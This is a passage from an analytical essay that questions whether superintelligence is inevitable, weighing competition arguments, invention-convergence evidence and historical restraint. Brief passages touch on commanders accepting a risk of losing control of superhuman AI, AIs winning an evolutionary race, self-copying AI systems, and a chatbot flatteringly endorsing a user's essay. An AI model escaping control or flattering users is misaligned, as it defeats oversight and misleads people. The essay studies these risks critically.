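Accelerationists also have trouble explaining why they need to campaign for superintelligence if it will arrive whatever people do. They could answer that campaigning will bring the benefits sooner, but that argument depends on the benefits being real, not on any tendency of the universe. Hendrycks replies on their own cosmic scale that each year of delay would lose at most a few galaxies that could have been colonised, which is tiny compared with the risk of ruining the whole future by rushing.

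Verdon could still argue that people who refuse to grow will lose out to those who don't. This repeats the claim about selection among companies and states, and it is again unclear whether so few competitors form a population. The argument also doesn't show that the winners would be worth having, since even harmful things can outgrow their competitors, as cancer cells outgrow the healthy cells around them.

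## How the three layers combine

People who think superintelligence is inevitable usually combine commercial competition, strategic competition and evolutionary selection into one layered argument. If one company holds back, its competitors carry on. If a government stops all its companies, a foreign government carries on. If most companies and governments hold back, the few that don't will outgrow the rest. The combined argument looks stronger than any single layer because if one fails, the others remain. Whether it is stronger depends on whether the layers are separate causes and whether one event could remove them all.

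### From two races to an evolutionary process

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside give a well-known layered account in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, beginning with armies. AI speeds up fighting until people can't follow it, so commanders hand more decisions to AI, which speeds up fighting again. A military leader might estimate a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman AI if weapons are given more autonomy, but a 99 per cent chance of losing a war if they aren't. Hendrycks and his colleagues think a rational leader could accept the 10 per cent chance of extinction.

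That depends on how bad the leader thinks extinction is. Suppose that building the weapons removes any risk of defeat, and that refraining removes any risk of extinction. Building is then better only if 0.99 times the badness of defeat is more than 0.10 times the badness of extinction, so extinction must be less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat. A leader who thought it a thousand times as bad would refrain. If the enemy builds the same weapons, building them no longer removes the risk of defeat, and the case for building them gets weaker.

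The next layer is companies. Ford planned to design and manufacture the Pinto in only 25 months because imported cars were taking its customers, and it delivered a car whose fuel tank could explode in a rear collision. A jury later held Ford liable. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside use the case to show that competition makes companies careless, and it is good evidence for that. But Ford could have sold a small car with a safer tank, so the case doesn't show that the dangerous product was unavoidable.

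Finally, they reframe both races as one evolutionary trend, which the AIs themselves win rather than any country or company. One of their examples is OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015 and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 because it needed capital to keep up with richer rivals. Anthropic's founders worried about safety, but the company then became convinced that it had to commercialise too. They write that such people's values "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures".

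They believe the races will continue by default unless people coordinate, which is weaker than the claim that superintelligence is inevitable. Their chapter ends by recommending safety regulation, international agreements with strong verification, and perhaps public control of general-purpose AI, for example through a joint project like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. These remedies would make little sense if they thought the races could not be stopped.

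A. Nobody, in *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, goes much further. The pseudonymous author wrote this essay with ChatGPT's help and posted it in 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. It concludes that there is no realistic way to stop AGI before it escapes human control, and it names four pressures:

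- game theory ("If we don't build AGI, someone else will")
- corporate incentives
- competition between governments
- technological determinism ("If it can be built, it will be built")

These four reasons reduce to two, commercial and strategic competition. Game theory describes how companies and governments compete, so it adds nothing to the two items that follow it. The last item repeats Gabor's law, which is close to the essay's conclusion and so can't do much to support it.

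The essay also argues that agreement about the danger would not stop AGI from being built. If every chief executive thought AGI was dangerous, the market would still force them to build it; if every world leader did, they would develop it in secret; and if every scientist did, someone less cautious would replace them. Each case changes the minds of one group and leaves the pressure from the others unchanged. The cases leave out the possibility that world leaders and chief executives are alarmed at the same time, in which case the leaders could change the market that is supposed to force the executives.

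A. Nobody calls a worldwide moratorium enforced by all governments "the only real solution", but rejects it because countries will always assume that others are cheating. Inspection is the usual answer to that fear, but the essay argues that AI development can happen in a basement "with enough computing power". At present, enough computing power for a frontier model would not fit in a basement, and the leading developers have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to get it. The claim could become true if computing gets much cheaper.

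The author also asked ChatGPT whether it had merely been agreeing, and it answered that it had looked for flaws and found very few. A reader commented that a language model tends to reinforce whatever framing the user gives it. The reader is right, so the chatbot's approval shouldn't count as a second opinion.

The essay no longer seems to be online. A later copy of *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction* on a mirror site has the readers' comments but neither the essay nor its author's replies. This doesn't show that the author changed their mind. In July 2025, *Driven to Extinction* (funnyfranco, 2025) announced under the same pen name that the essays had grown into a book. The book's first chapter is slightly more careful. It still refers to inevitability, but it calls AGI "overwhelmingly unlikely" to stay under human control for long, whereas the essay said flatly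 that it would not.

### Dafoe's military-economic adaptationism

The political scientist Allan Dafoe published a more careful theory of technological determinism in 2015. He thought scholars mostly used the term as an insult, and he wanted a version of the idea that could be true. Dafoe has since joined Google DeepMind, one of the developers whose behaviour such a theory would have to explain.

He calls the theory military-economic adaptationism, and it works in three steps:

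1. Societies vary in the technologies they adopt and in how they organise themselves around them. They may choose for any reason, including religion, habit or chance.
2. Economic and military competition punishes societies that fall behind. They become poor, lose wars, or copy their rivals to avoid either fate.
3. Over long periods, the arrangements that remain are the ones that competition allows. History then looks as though technology had determined it, although each choice was open when people made it.

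Japan's rulers, for example, kept out most foreign trade for more than two centuries, until American warships forced them to open their ports in the 1850s. Within a few decades, a new government had built railways, factories and a modern army. The broad outcome looks almost automatic, because Japan's leaders could see what the Western powers had done to China, but the details look much less so. The Japanese fought a civil war over who should govern, and the army modeled itself first on France and then on Germany.

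The process the theory describes takes time. Imagine 100 societies that refuse some technology, each with a 10 per cent chance per decade of being conquered or giving in. We should expect about 90 to be still refusing after ten years and about 35 after a century. After five centuries there would probably be one or none. A historian looking back over the five centuries would say that refusal was impossible, even though in any given decade about 90 per cent of the societies still refusing continued to do so.

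The word "adaptationism" comes from biology. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, whose conditions for natural selection Hendrycks uses, criticised biologists who assumed that every trait exists because it was useful. Someone explaining why a technology spread can just as easily make up a competitive advantage for it. To avoid this, anyone using Dafoe's theory has to say beforehand which technologies help their adopters and how.

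The theory explains why societies adopt technologies that make them richer or stronger, but whether superintelligence would do so is disputed. It would do neither if it ended in loss of control. Competition might still lead to superintelligence through a series of profitable steps, but the theory would then have to show that people would not notice the danger in time or would continue despite it.

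Dafoe treats his theory as a special case of sociotechnical selectionism, a more general theory in which many things besides wars and markets can determine which arrangements survive. Under the general theory, constructivists, who hold that social groups shape technologies by what they want from them, would be right about any technologies whose survival depends on laws or public taste.

The economist Robert Heilbroner described a quicker mechanism. His 1967 essay "Do Machines Make History?" took up Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you the feudal lord and the steam-mill the industrial capitalist. In a later essay for a collection edited by Merritt Roe Smith, he proposed that an economic "force field" connects machines to history. A new machine changes costs and prices. People who want to earn more or spend less respond in much the same way, so thousands of separate decisions line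 up without anyone coordinating them, like iron filings around a magnet.

This can happen without any society losing a war. If AI cut the cost of checking a contract from $100 to $5, most law firms would start using it within a few years, long before their slower competitors went bankrupt. The force field therefore explains whatever happens in the next decade better than slow elimination does. It is also easier to change, because taxes and liability laws affect prices too. Heilbroner limited technological determinism to a period of history when capitalism had freed technical change but the institutions for guiding it were still weak.

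Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, reports that historians who have looked closely at where technologies come from generally conclude that they are social products, which democracies can control. This need not contradict Heilbroner or Dafoe, because it may be true of the cases those historians studied but not of longer periods.

### The scale of the next ten years

Dafoe's answer to the dispute is that determinist claims tend to hold on large scales and constructivist claims on small ones. Over centuries and across many societies, competition has time to remove whatever does badly, but a handful of people can decide what happens over a few years.

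The historian Thomas Misa, who also wrote for Smith, had similarly noticed that historians who survey long periods tend to find determinism, while those who study particular companies or people tend to find choice. The method may explain part of this difference. A history of two centuries has no space to describe the meetings where people almost decided otherwise, so it can make events look more determined than they were.

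Ten years is a small scale in calendar time, and the number of actors is also small, since a few companies and two governments matter most. But a determinist could reply that we should count rounds of competition instead of years. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a decade might contain as much competition as a century did in the age of steam. If a company or country that held back had a 50 per cent chance each year of collapsing or giving in, its chance of holding out for ten years would be about 0.1 per cent. If the yearly chance was 10 per cent, its chance of holding out would be about 35 per cent.

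OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's weaker quarter in 2026 suggest that companies are not punished that quickly, though both were too brief to show what would happen to one that stopped for a year.

A country that slows down may take even longer to suffer militarily. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) uses the history of electricity to argue that general-purpose technologies affect military strength broadly but only after a delay, partly by making the rest of the economy more productive. If AI follows this pattern, a country that slowed down for several years would have time to see the danger and catch up. But if an AI rapidly improved itself, the military effects might come sooner, and a few years could be decisive.

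The next ten years therefore look more like Dafoe's small scale than his large one, unless AI itself greatly speeds up competition. Anyone who expects that speedup needs evidence about how quickly AI will improve. The long history of competition can't prove it, because competition took generations in most of that history.

Unlike railways, superintelligence could change everyone's situation through a single project. This partly helps the determinist, because competition wouldn't have to wear down the countries that refuse, one after another. But it also means that the outcome could depend on what happens inside one company or government, which is the kind of event that constructivists explain best.

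### Adding up the layers

Suppose, for illustration, that each layer alone has an 80 per cent chance of being enough to bring about superintelligence. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so the chance that at least one is enough is 99.2 per cent. Something like this calculation makes the layered argument persuasive, although few people write it down.

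Now suppose that the layers fail only together. An enforced agreement between the states that host the computing power could stop all three. Companies there could not train the forbidden models, each government could check that the others were complying, and reckless companies could not outgrow careful ones by training those models. If such an agreement has a 20 per cent chance, and nothing else would stop any layer, the chance that at least one layer is enough is 80 per cent, the same as with a single layer.

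Engineers call this common-cause failure. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had many emergency generators, but in 2011 a single tsunami flooded most of them.

The truth could also lie between these extremes. Let *s* be the chance of an event that disables all three layers. If it doesn't happen, let each layer fail independently with probability *f*. To keep each layer's total chance of failure at 20 per cent, *f* must satisfy

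*s* + (1 − *s*)*f* = 0.2.

The chance that at least one layer is enough is then 1 − *s* − (1 − *s*)*f*³.

| Chance of a shared failure (*s*) | Chance that at least one layer is enough |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.2% |
| 5% | 94.6% |
| 10% | 89.9% |
| 15% | 85.0% |
| 20% | 80.0% |

The probability that someone builds superintelligence is always close to 1 − *s*, where *s* is the chance of a shared failure, and adding layers can't raise it above that. If *s* is 10 per cent, even a hundred layers would leave a 10 per cent chance that nobody builds it. Showing that no single event could remove the existing pressures would therefore strengthen the argument more than finding new ones.

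Other things besides an agreement could have this effect. Superintelligence might be impossible, or too expensive for anyone to build, in which case no amount of competition would produce it. A war over Taiwan could destroy factories that every developer depends on, though this would probably cause only a delay. A terrible accident might frighten investors, voters and generals at the same time.

Defenders of the layered argument can answer that when some layers fail, others would make up for them. If investors lost interest in AI, a government that feared China might pay for the data centres itself. When one layer takes over as another fails, the combined chance can be higher than 99.2 per cent, and in principle it could reach 100. This is a good reply to someone who expects a stock-market crash to end the race, but not to someone who expects an enforced agreement to end it, because the government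 that would have to step in would be a party to the agreement.

The layers can also depend on one another in a way that weakens the argument. American officials often say they can't restrict AI companies because China would get ahead. In that case the strategic layer protects the commercial route from regulation rather than providing a second route to superintelligence, and if officials stopped fearing China, they might regulate and block both. In the extreme case, superintelligence would require all three layers at once, and the chance would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, if they were independent. The same three layers can therefore support an estimate of 51, 80 or 99 per cent, depending on how they are connected.

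Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology most benefits armies that can draw on a strong industry in it. This suggests that commercial and strategic competition are closely connected. A government that wants military AI would have a reason to support its AI companies, because its army would suffer if they did badly.

The chance of an agreement also depends on what people believe about it, unlike the chance of a tsunami. An official who puts the chance of an agreement at 20 per cent is partly predicting what people like himself will do.

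### Counting the same competition twice

The calculation so far has counted selection as a third cause, but it isn't a separate cause when it works only through companies and states. Suppose a developer skips its safety tests, releases its model first and takes most of a careful rival's customers, forcing the rival to close. An economist would say that competition rewarded haste, and an evolutionary theorist would say that the market selected hasty companies. Both are describing the same event, so the calculation should count it only once.

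Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside show how easily competition and selection get counted separately. Their evidence that evolutionary pressure overrides good intentions is that OpenAI needed capital to keep up with better-funded rivals, and that Anthropic decided it had to commercialise. These facts about commercial competition can support the evolutionary description, but anyone who has already counted them for the commercial layer can't count them again. Dafoe's theory avoids this mistake because in it economic and military competition do the selecting, so selection is not an extra force.

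Counting the same evidence more than once can make a large difference. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that competition will or won't force developers to keep going, and then sees evidence that is four times as likely if it will. The odds should move from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80 per cent. If this person hears the same evidence described as a market race, then as a security problem and then as natural selection, and updates each time, the odds become 64:1, or more than 98 per cent, even though the second and third descriptions added no new evidence.

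The evolutionary description is still useful because it explains why the other two layers might last. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian pointed out that companies would come to look like profit-seekers even if their managers never tried to maximise profit, since companies that happened to make losses would disappear. In AI, persuading today's managers to slow down may not be enough if less cautious ones replace them. That is a reason to raise the estimate for the commercial layer, perhaps from 80 to 85 per cent. It doesn't make selection a separate layer, and an agreement that also covered the replacements would stop selection too.

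Selection among AI systems that copy themselves without human help would be a separate cause, since it could continue after companies and states had stopped competing. But it can begin only after someone has built such systems, so it can't be the reason they build them.

Removing selection from the calculation leaves two layers. If the layers are independent, the chance that at least one is enough falls from 99.2 to 96 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of a shared failure, it falls by only one percentage point, from 89.9 to 88.9 per cent.

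## Evidence that inventions converge

Competition can explain why people want a technology, but it doesn't show that any of them will work out how to build it. Some people who believe superintelligence is inevitable therefore cite evidence of convergence, where inventors or societies independently arrive at the same technology. If somebody would have invented the telephone in the 1870s without Alexander Graham Bell, perhaps somebody will build superintelligence without OpenAI or any other particular company.

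### Mechanize's historical case

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make this argument in *The future of AI is already written*, published on the website of their start-up, Mechanize. They describe technology as a tree in which each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding. They say people discover this tree rather than design it. They expect humanity to end up with much the same inventions, in "roughly the same order" and by much the same route, whatever it chooses. They conclude that people can only speed up the automation of all work or wait for others to do it.

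One kind of historical evidence offered for convergence is simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through the solution. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice of an almost identical design.

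Writers disagree about whether Bell or Gray filed first that day. Barnett and his co-founders report that Bell's was the fifth filing and Gray's the thirty-ninth, while the technology writer Kevin Kelly says Gray filed three hours before Bell. Either way, Bell was not the only person who could have introduced the telephone. But Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, says Gray's lawyer advised him to drop his claim because he thought the telephone wasn't worth serious attention, so it is less clear that Gray would have turned his design into a business.

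The other kind of evidence comes from civilisations that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the peoples of the Americas had been separated from those of Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated farming, cities with street grids, cotton clothing, currency, stone monuments, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They compare this convergence to that of vertebrate and octopus eyes, which evolved separately but both work like cameras.

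They admit that governments have restrained nuclear power and human cloning, but argue that nuclear power had substitutes such as coal, and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They conclude that restraint fails when a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. Luke Drago, the co-founder of another AI start-up, points out in a reply that this is narrower than the claim about the whole tree.

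Their examples of failed control include the printing press, British industrial machinery and encryption software. Smugglers carried British machine designs abroad in the nineteenth century, and encryption spread over the internet in the 1990s despite American restrictions. But all these technologies already existed when governments tried to control them, so the cases show how hard it is to stop an invention from spreading, not that somebody was bound to invent it. Drago makes the same distinction between diffusion and invention in *Technocalvinism*.

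### How often people make the same discovery

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 cases of simultaneous invention and concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is. In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton went further. He proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), and that discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need a special explanation. Many second discoveries never happen because scientists usually stop working on a problem when they hear that somebody else has solved it. Merton's own theory is an example of a multiple discovery, since scholars of many kinds had repeatedly noticed the pattern since the early nineteenth century, as he observed (Merton, 1963).

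In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. A ban on research would affect the second condition by reducing the number of investigators, and we can't infer what would happen under a ban from a list of discoveries that nobody tried to ban.

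Such a list also can't show how common multiple discovery is, because its compilers looked only for cases of it. The economist Matt Clancy therefore looked for studies that begin with a whole population of discoveries. In a 1966 survey of nearly 2,000 American academics, about 63 per cent said that another researcher had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2 per cent said this had already happened to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance for a whole project would be about 2.5 per cent. In the shared database where researchers must deposit the protein structures they find, separate teams had worked on the same or closely related proteins in 2.9 per cent of cases. American patent disputes suggest a far lower rate, about 0.02 per cent of successful applications.

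At these rates, most ideas that one team abandons would still be unpublished 20 years later. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). Important ideas attract more people, though, and at 10 per cent a year that chance falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concludes in *How common is independent discovery?* that the main ideas in human knowledge are robust but the smaller ones that build on them are not. He thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are looking for them.

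In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, found much higher rates among famous inventions. He took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia list of inventions that changed history. For 105 of them (55 per cent), at least two people had described a workable idea or seriously tried to build it. For 72 (38 per cent), at least two had succeeded or come close. These findings fit Clancy's view that important problems attract many inventors. They give less support to the legal scholar Lemley's claim, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, that almost all significant technologies have two or more near-simultaneous inventors.

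Many people can see in advance that superintelligence would be a very important invention. That makes it more like the telephone than a random academic paper, and the evidence makes it unlikely that building it depends on one genius.

### The inventions that nobody made

Potter's percentages cover only inventions that somebody made. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price published a model that suggests how many inventions might have been missed. In the model, 1,000 blindfolded people each reach up into a tree with 1,000 apples and grasp one at random. The chance that a given person misses a given apple is 999/1,000, so the chance that everyone misses it is (999/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

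If the apples are possible discoveries, there is a mean of one discoverer for each. The number of people who make any given discovery then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting rare events that happen independently. If the mean is *m*, the chance that exactly *k* people make the discovery is

*P*(*k*) = *m*ᵏe⁻ᵐ/*k*!

With *m* = 1, this gives:

| Number of discoverers | Chance | Expected among 1,000 possible discoveries | Cases on Merton's list |
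|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 368 | – |
| 1 | 36.8% | 368 | – |
| 2 | 18.4% | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 0.06% | 0.6 | at least 8 |

In the model, about 37 per cent of the possible discoveries have no discoverer during the period, another 37 per cent have one, and the remaining 26 per cent have more than one. The model matches Merton's list well for discoveries with two, three or four discoverers. The psychologist Dean Simonton later fitted the same kind of curve to a much larger collection of cases. Kelly takes the fit to mean that who makes which discovery is essentially random.

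So simultaneous invention can be common even in a world that misses more than a third of what it could have invented. In the model, 42 per cent of discoveries have more than one discoverer, close to Potter's 38 per cent. Someone who looked only at the discoveries that were made would see how often people converged, but not the 368 apples that nobody picked.

Discoveries missed in one period are still available to the next group of people. If each period has the same mean, about 5 per cent of the possible discoveries remain after three periods and less than 1 per cent after five. This supports the claim that people eventually make almost every discovery, but not the claim that they make any particular one by a given date.

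Even the claim that discoveries are eventually made depends on every discovery being equally easy to find. Suppose half have a mean of two discoverers per period and the other half a mean of zero because nobody is looking for them. The overall mean is still one, but 57 per cent of the discoveries remain unmade after the first period, and half are never made.

Some evidence suggests that the chances are very unequal. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined four collections of multiple discoveries, including Merton's and Simonton's, and found that discoveries with many discoverers are much more common than a Poisson distribution predicts. The bottom row of the table suggests this for Merton's list. One likely reason is that some problems attract far more people than others. In the protein database that Clancy describes, the most popular group of proteins received almost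 50 times as many submissions as the typical one.

Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. Their largest new collection groups influential papers that displaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later researchers cited the new work instead of the old. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for instance, independently reworked Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of mathematics. But two papers could displace the same predecessor even if one paper's author had read the other. The measure is also fragile because, according to *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), one missing citation can move it from one end of its scale to the other. It can also miss real simultaneous discoveries when one paper cites the other. The collection contains only breakthroughs that happened, so it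 can't show that every possible breakthrough will happen.

Whether superintelligence is inevitable depends largely on how far people could change the average number of teams that succeed in building it. Suppose that, without any restraint, an average of three teams would succeed independently over the next 30 years. The chance that none did would be e⁻³, or 5 per cent. If an enforced ban lowered the average to 0.1, that chance would rise to 90 per cent.

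### Scientists and societies that worked apart

A better test of convergence is whether people who are cut off from each other still make the same discoveries. During the First World War, scientists on each side received enemy journals more than a year late, and the titles of the two sides' papers grew less similar each year. Clancy also describes how the Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might be able to help. When the Soviet Union opened up, he found that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems.

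Nuclear physicists in the Second World War converged much more closely. Kelly reports a study by the physicist and historian Spencer Weart of teams in several countries that were secretly trying to release atomic energy. Six teams found the same formula for when a chain reaction would sustain itself, though they wrote it in different ways, and a seventh, in Japan, came close. Four of the six treated the formula as mere theory, while two used it in their experiments, and only one of those two built a bomb.

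The difference is probably that the mathematicians could choose their problems, while the physicists all pursued the same goal, starting from the recent discovery of nuclear fission. AI developers are more like the physicists. Even if they worked in isolation from now on, they would still want more capable models and would probably find many of the same methods. But the physicists' case also shows that several teams can find the knowledge behind a weapon without all of them building it.

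The separation between the Aztecs and the Spanish lasted much longer, but Barnett and his co-founders list only what the two had in common. A measure of convergence must also count the technologies that only one society had. If two societies each adopted 50 of 100 possible technologies at random, they would share 25 on average, and a list of those 25 would look like striking evidence of convergence. The Spanish, unlike the Aztecs, had iron tools, guns and ocean-going ships. The Aztecs knew about wheels but put them only on toys, as Drago notes. He doubts that a lack of animals to pull carts fully explains this, since people could have pushed wheelbarrows.

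The comparison also contains fewer independent cases than it seems to. Zero reached Spain from India through the Arab world, so the Spanish did not develop it themselves. Trade and conquest connected most of Europe, Asia and North Africa, so many of their shared technologies had spread from one place to another. Farming and writing did arise separately in the Americas, which is good evidence that people tend to find some very useful things, but little evidence that they tend to find more specialised technologies.

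According to a colleague's summary in *human agency at stake*, Ilija Lichkovski, another critic of Mechanize, objects that technological paths diverge instead of converging. He holds that history follows a power law, in which a few rare events have much larger effects than everything else. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. If he had reported it as real, a nuclear war might have followed.

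Petrov's decision is good evidence that one person can matter enormously. But a rare event can change who invents something, when, and what they use it for without changing whether anyone ever invents it. To refute the claim that superintelligence will arrive eventually, Lichkovski would have to point to events that would block it permanently, and a nuclear war might only delay it. His objection is stronger against predictions for the next ten years, when a single accident or decision could make a large difference. The colleague still believes that automation is inevitable and thinks Lichkovski puts too much weight on individual will.

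The claim that humanity will develop technology in roughly the same way is weaker still. *Water Above the Ocean*, which accepts a good deal of technological determinism, compares AI with the end of the British Empire. Independence was perhaps inevitable for both Canada and India. But Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while the end of British rule in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

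Someone who believes in convergence might answer that what the Aztecs did with wheels is irrelevant, because AI comes from modern industrial societies. This raises the reference-class problem, which is that the answer can depend on which past cases we choose for comparison. Suppose that four out of four industrial societies adopted some technology, but only two out of six premodern ones did. The adoption rate is 100 per cent if we count only the industrial societies and 60 per cent if we count all ten.

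Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, argues in *No True Scotland* (2026) against excluding premodern societies whose technologies diverged. He considers five ways of deciding which societies were technological enough to count, and finds problems with each:

- Monuments, roads and armies. If we pick societies because they had these things, it is circular to say that all civilisations converged on them.
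- Lasting art. Wooden towers that the Kushan people built near modern Peshawar were at least 400 feet tall, but they burned down, so we would overlook societies that built in wood.
- Good treatment of their people. Oppressive societies also developed important technologies.
- Resilience. Some advanced states fell to rivals who lacked their technology, as happened with the Sea Peoples at the end of the Bronze Age.
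- Contribution to the Industrial Revolution. Historians disagree about whether coal, population, printing or something else made it possible, so we don't know which earlier choices mattered.

Maas would include all these societies and then weigh each case separately. He accepts that we may learn more from recent societies because they are more like our own. Heilbroner's economic "force field" is one reason to think so, because people facing similar prices tend to make similar choices. But Barnett and his co-founders can't use the Aztecs, who were also premodern, as evidence of convergence and then set aside other societies for being premodern. One of these is Cahokia, a North American society that became powerful and complex without writing.

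People play what Maas calls "reference class tennis" with AI as well, comparing it with electricity, social media or nuclear weapons. The choice of comparison matters, because almost every country adopted electricity but only nine have nuclear weapons.

### Imitation among AI developers

Barnett and his co-founders cite AI itself as a sign that invention follows quickly once it becomes possible. They infer from the chip-maker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. But other inventions took much longer. The blog (Roughly) Daily quotes Potter on the maser, the forerunner of the laser, whose scientific and technical ingredients were in place for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. The supply of computing power also depends partly on how many chips AI companies choose to buy.

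How quickly developers match one another might seem like better evidence. The research group Epoch AI found in 2026 that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the most advanced models by a few months. So if one company can build a model, others will probably have a similar one soon.

But this is diffusion, not independent discovery. Researchers move between companies, read the same papers and use the same methods. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Drago argues was not the most profitable choice. Some developers probably train their models on Claude's answers. Counting each new model as a separate discovery would be like counting Thomas Hancock as an independent inventor of vulcanised rubber. According to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, he apparently began work only after obtaining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

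If Google had not invented the transformer, somebody else probably would have, because many researchers were working on similar problems. Nobody knows whether it would have taken one year or ten. Drago believes choices like Google's have brought general intelligence decades closer, but he doesn't show how long other researchers would have needed.

The difference between diffusion and independent discovery matters if the leading company stops. Followers that make their own discoveries would continue at the same speed, while those that rely on the leader's papers, products and former staff would catch up within months and then slow down. They would have to find the next improvements themselves. The leader would still lose its lead, as the commercial argument predicts, but the field might advance more slowly. The slowdown would be smaller if the leader's researchers and investors moved to the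 companies that kept going.

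## Technologies that were delayed, limited or abandoned

Convergence concerns what people invent when nobody stops them. To judge the premise that no restraint will hold, we need cases in which people tried to stop a technology or chose not to build something useful that they could have built. Researchers have collected many such cases, mostly to learn whether anyone could slow down AI.

### Lists of restraint

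The longest list of possible cases of technological restraint comes from Matthijs Maas, who counted about 160 candidates. He rated how strong each restraint was and how far its lessons apply to AGI, but said many of the cases needed much more analysis.

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives examples of technologies that were delayed or abandoned. For centuries, English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early form of the internet. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

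Some of these decisions didn't last. Maas includes nuclear-powered cruise missiles, which the United States gave up in 1964. But Russia claims to have flown one for more than 14,000 kilometres in 2025, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter standard. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could expect substantial value from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, then pick a promising one to study. Their catalogue, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, contains only three cases they have investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They estimate that holding back on these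 trials during the COVID-19 pandemic cost between $1 trillion and $10 trillion and led to between 100,000 and a million deaths. The catalogue lists about a dozen more cases, such as fracking and airships, as merely plausible.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace argues that the world "barely pursues any technologies". American regulators, for example, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also thinks economic forces are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, while bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This delay is good evidence that a valuable invention can wait for years. But nobody was holding penicillin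 back on purpose, and eleven years is a short delay if "inevitable" means only that something will happen eventually.

Like the lists of simultaneous inventions, these catalogues can't show how often restraint works, because their compilers went looking for successes. A list of 160 cases would be impressive out of 200 attempts at restraint, but much less so out of 10,000. Maas replies that his count is probably too low, because weapons that nobody built leave few records and people later tend to assume they would never have worked.

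### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than President John F. Kennedy feared. In March 1963 he said he was haunted by the thought of "10 nuclear powers instead of four" by 1970, as Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963* records. He also said there might be 15 or 20 by 1975, according to Realtime1960s' *Following are some highlights from President Kennedy’s news conference this evening*. SIPRI counts nine in 2026, still below his figure for 1970. Kennedy was warning about what would happen without a test-ban agreement, so his forecast wasn't simply wrong.

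The states that decided against nuclear weapons gave up a powerful protection against invasion. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which they abandoned. If each belonged to a different state, 71 to 76 per cent of those states have no nuclear weapons today. Borretti mentions Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland among the countries that once wanted them. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them around 1990.

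The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty gave inspectors a role in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, thinks political pressure mattered more than law. He adds that the secret of how a bomb works got out, but governments could still restrict access to the raw materials and key components because these were hard to make. The United States also offered its allies protection and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their nuclear weapons programmes.

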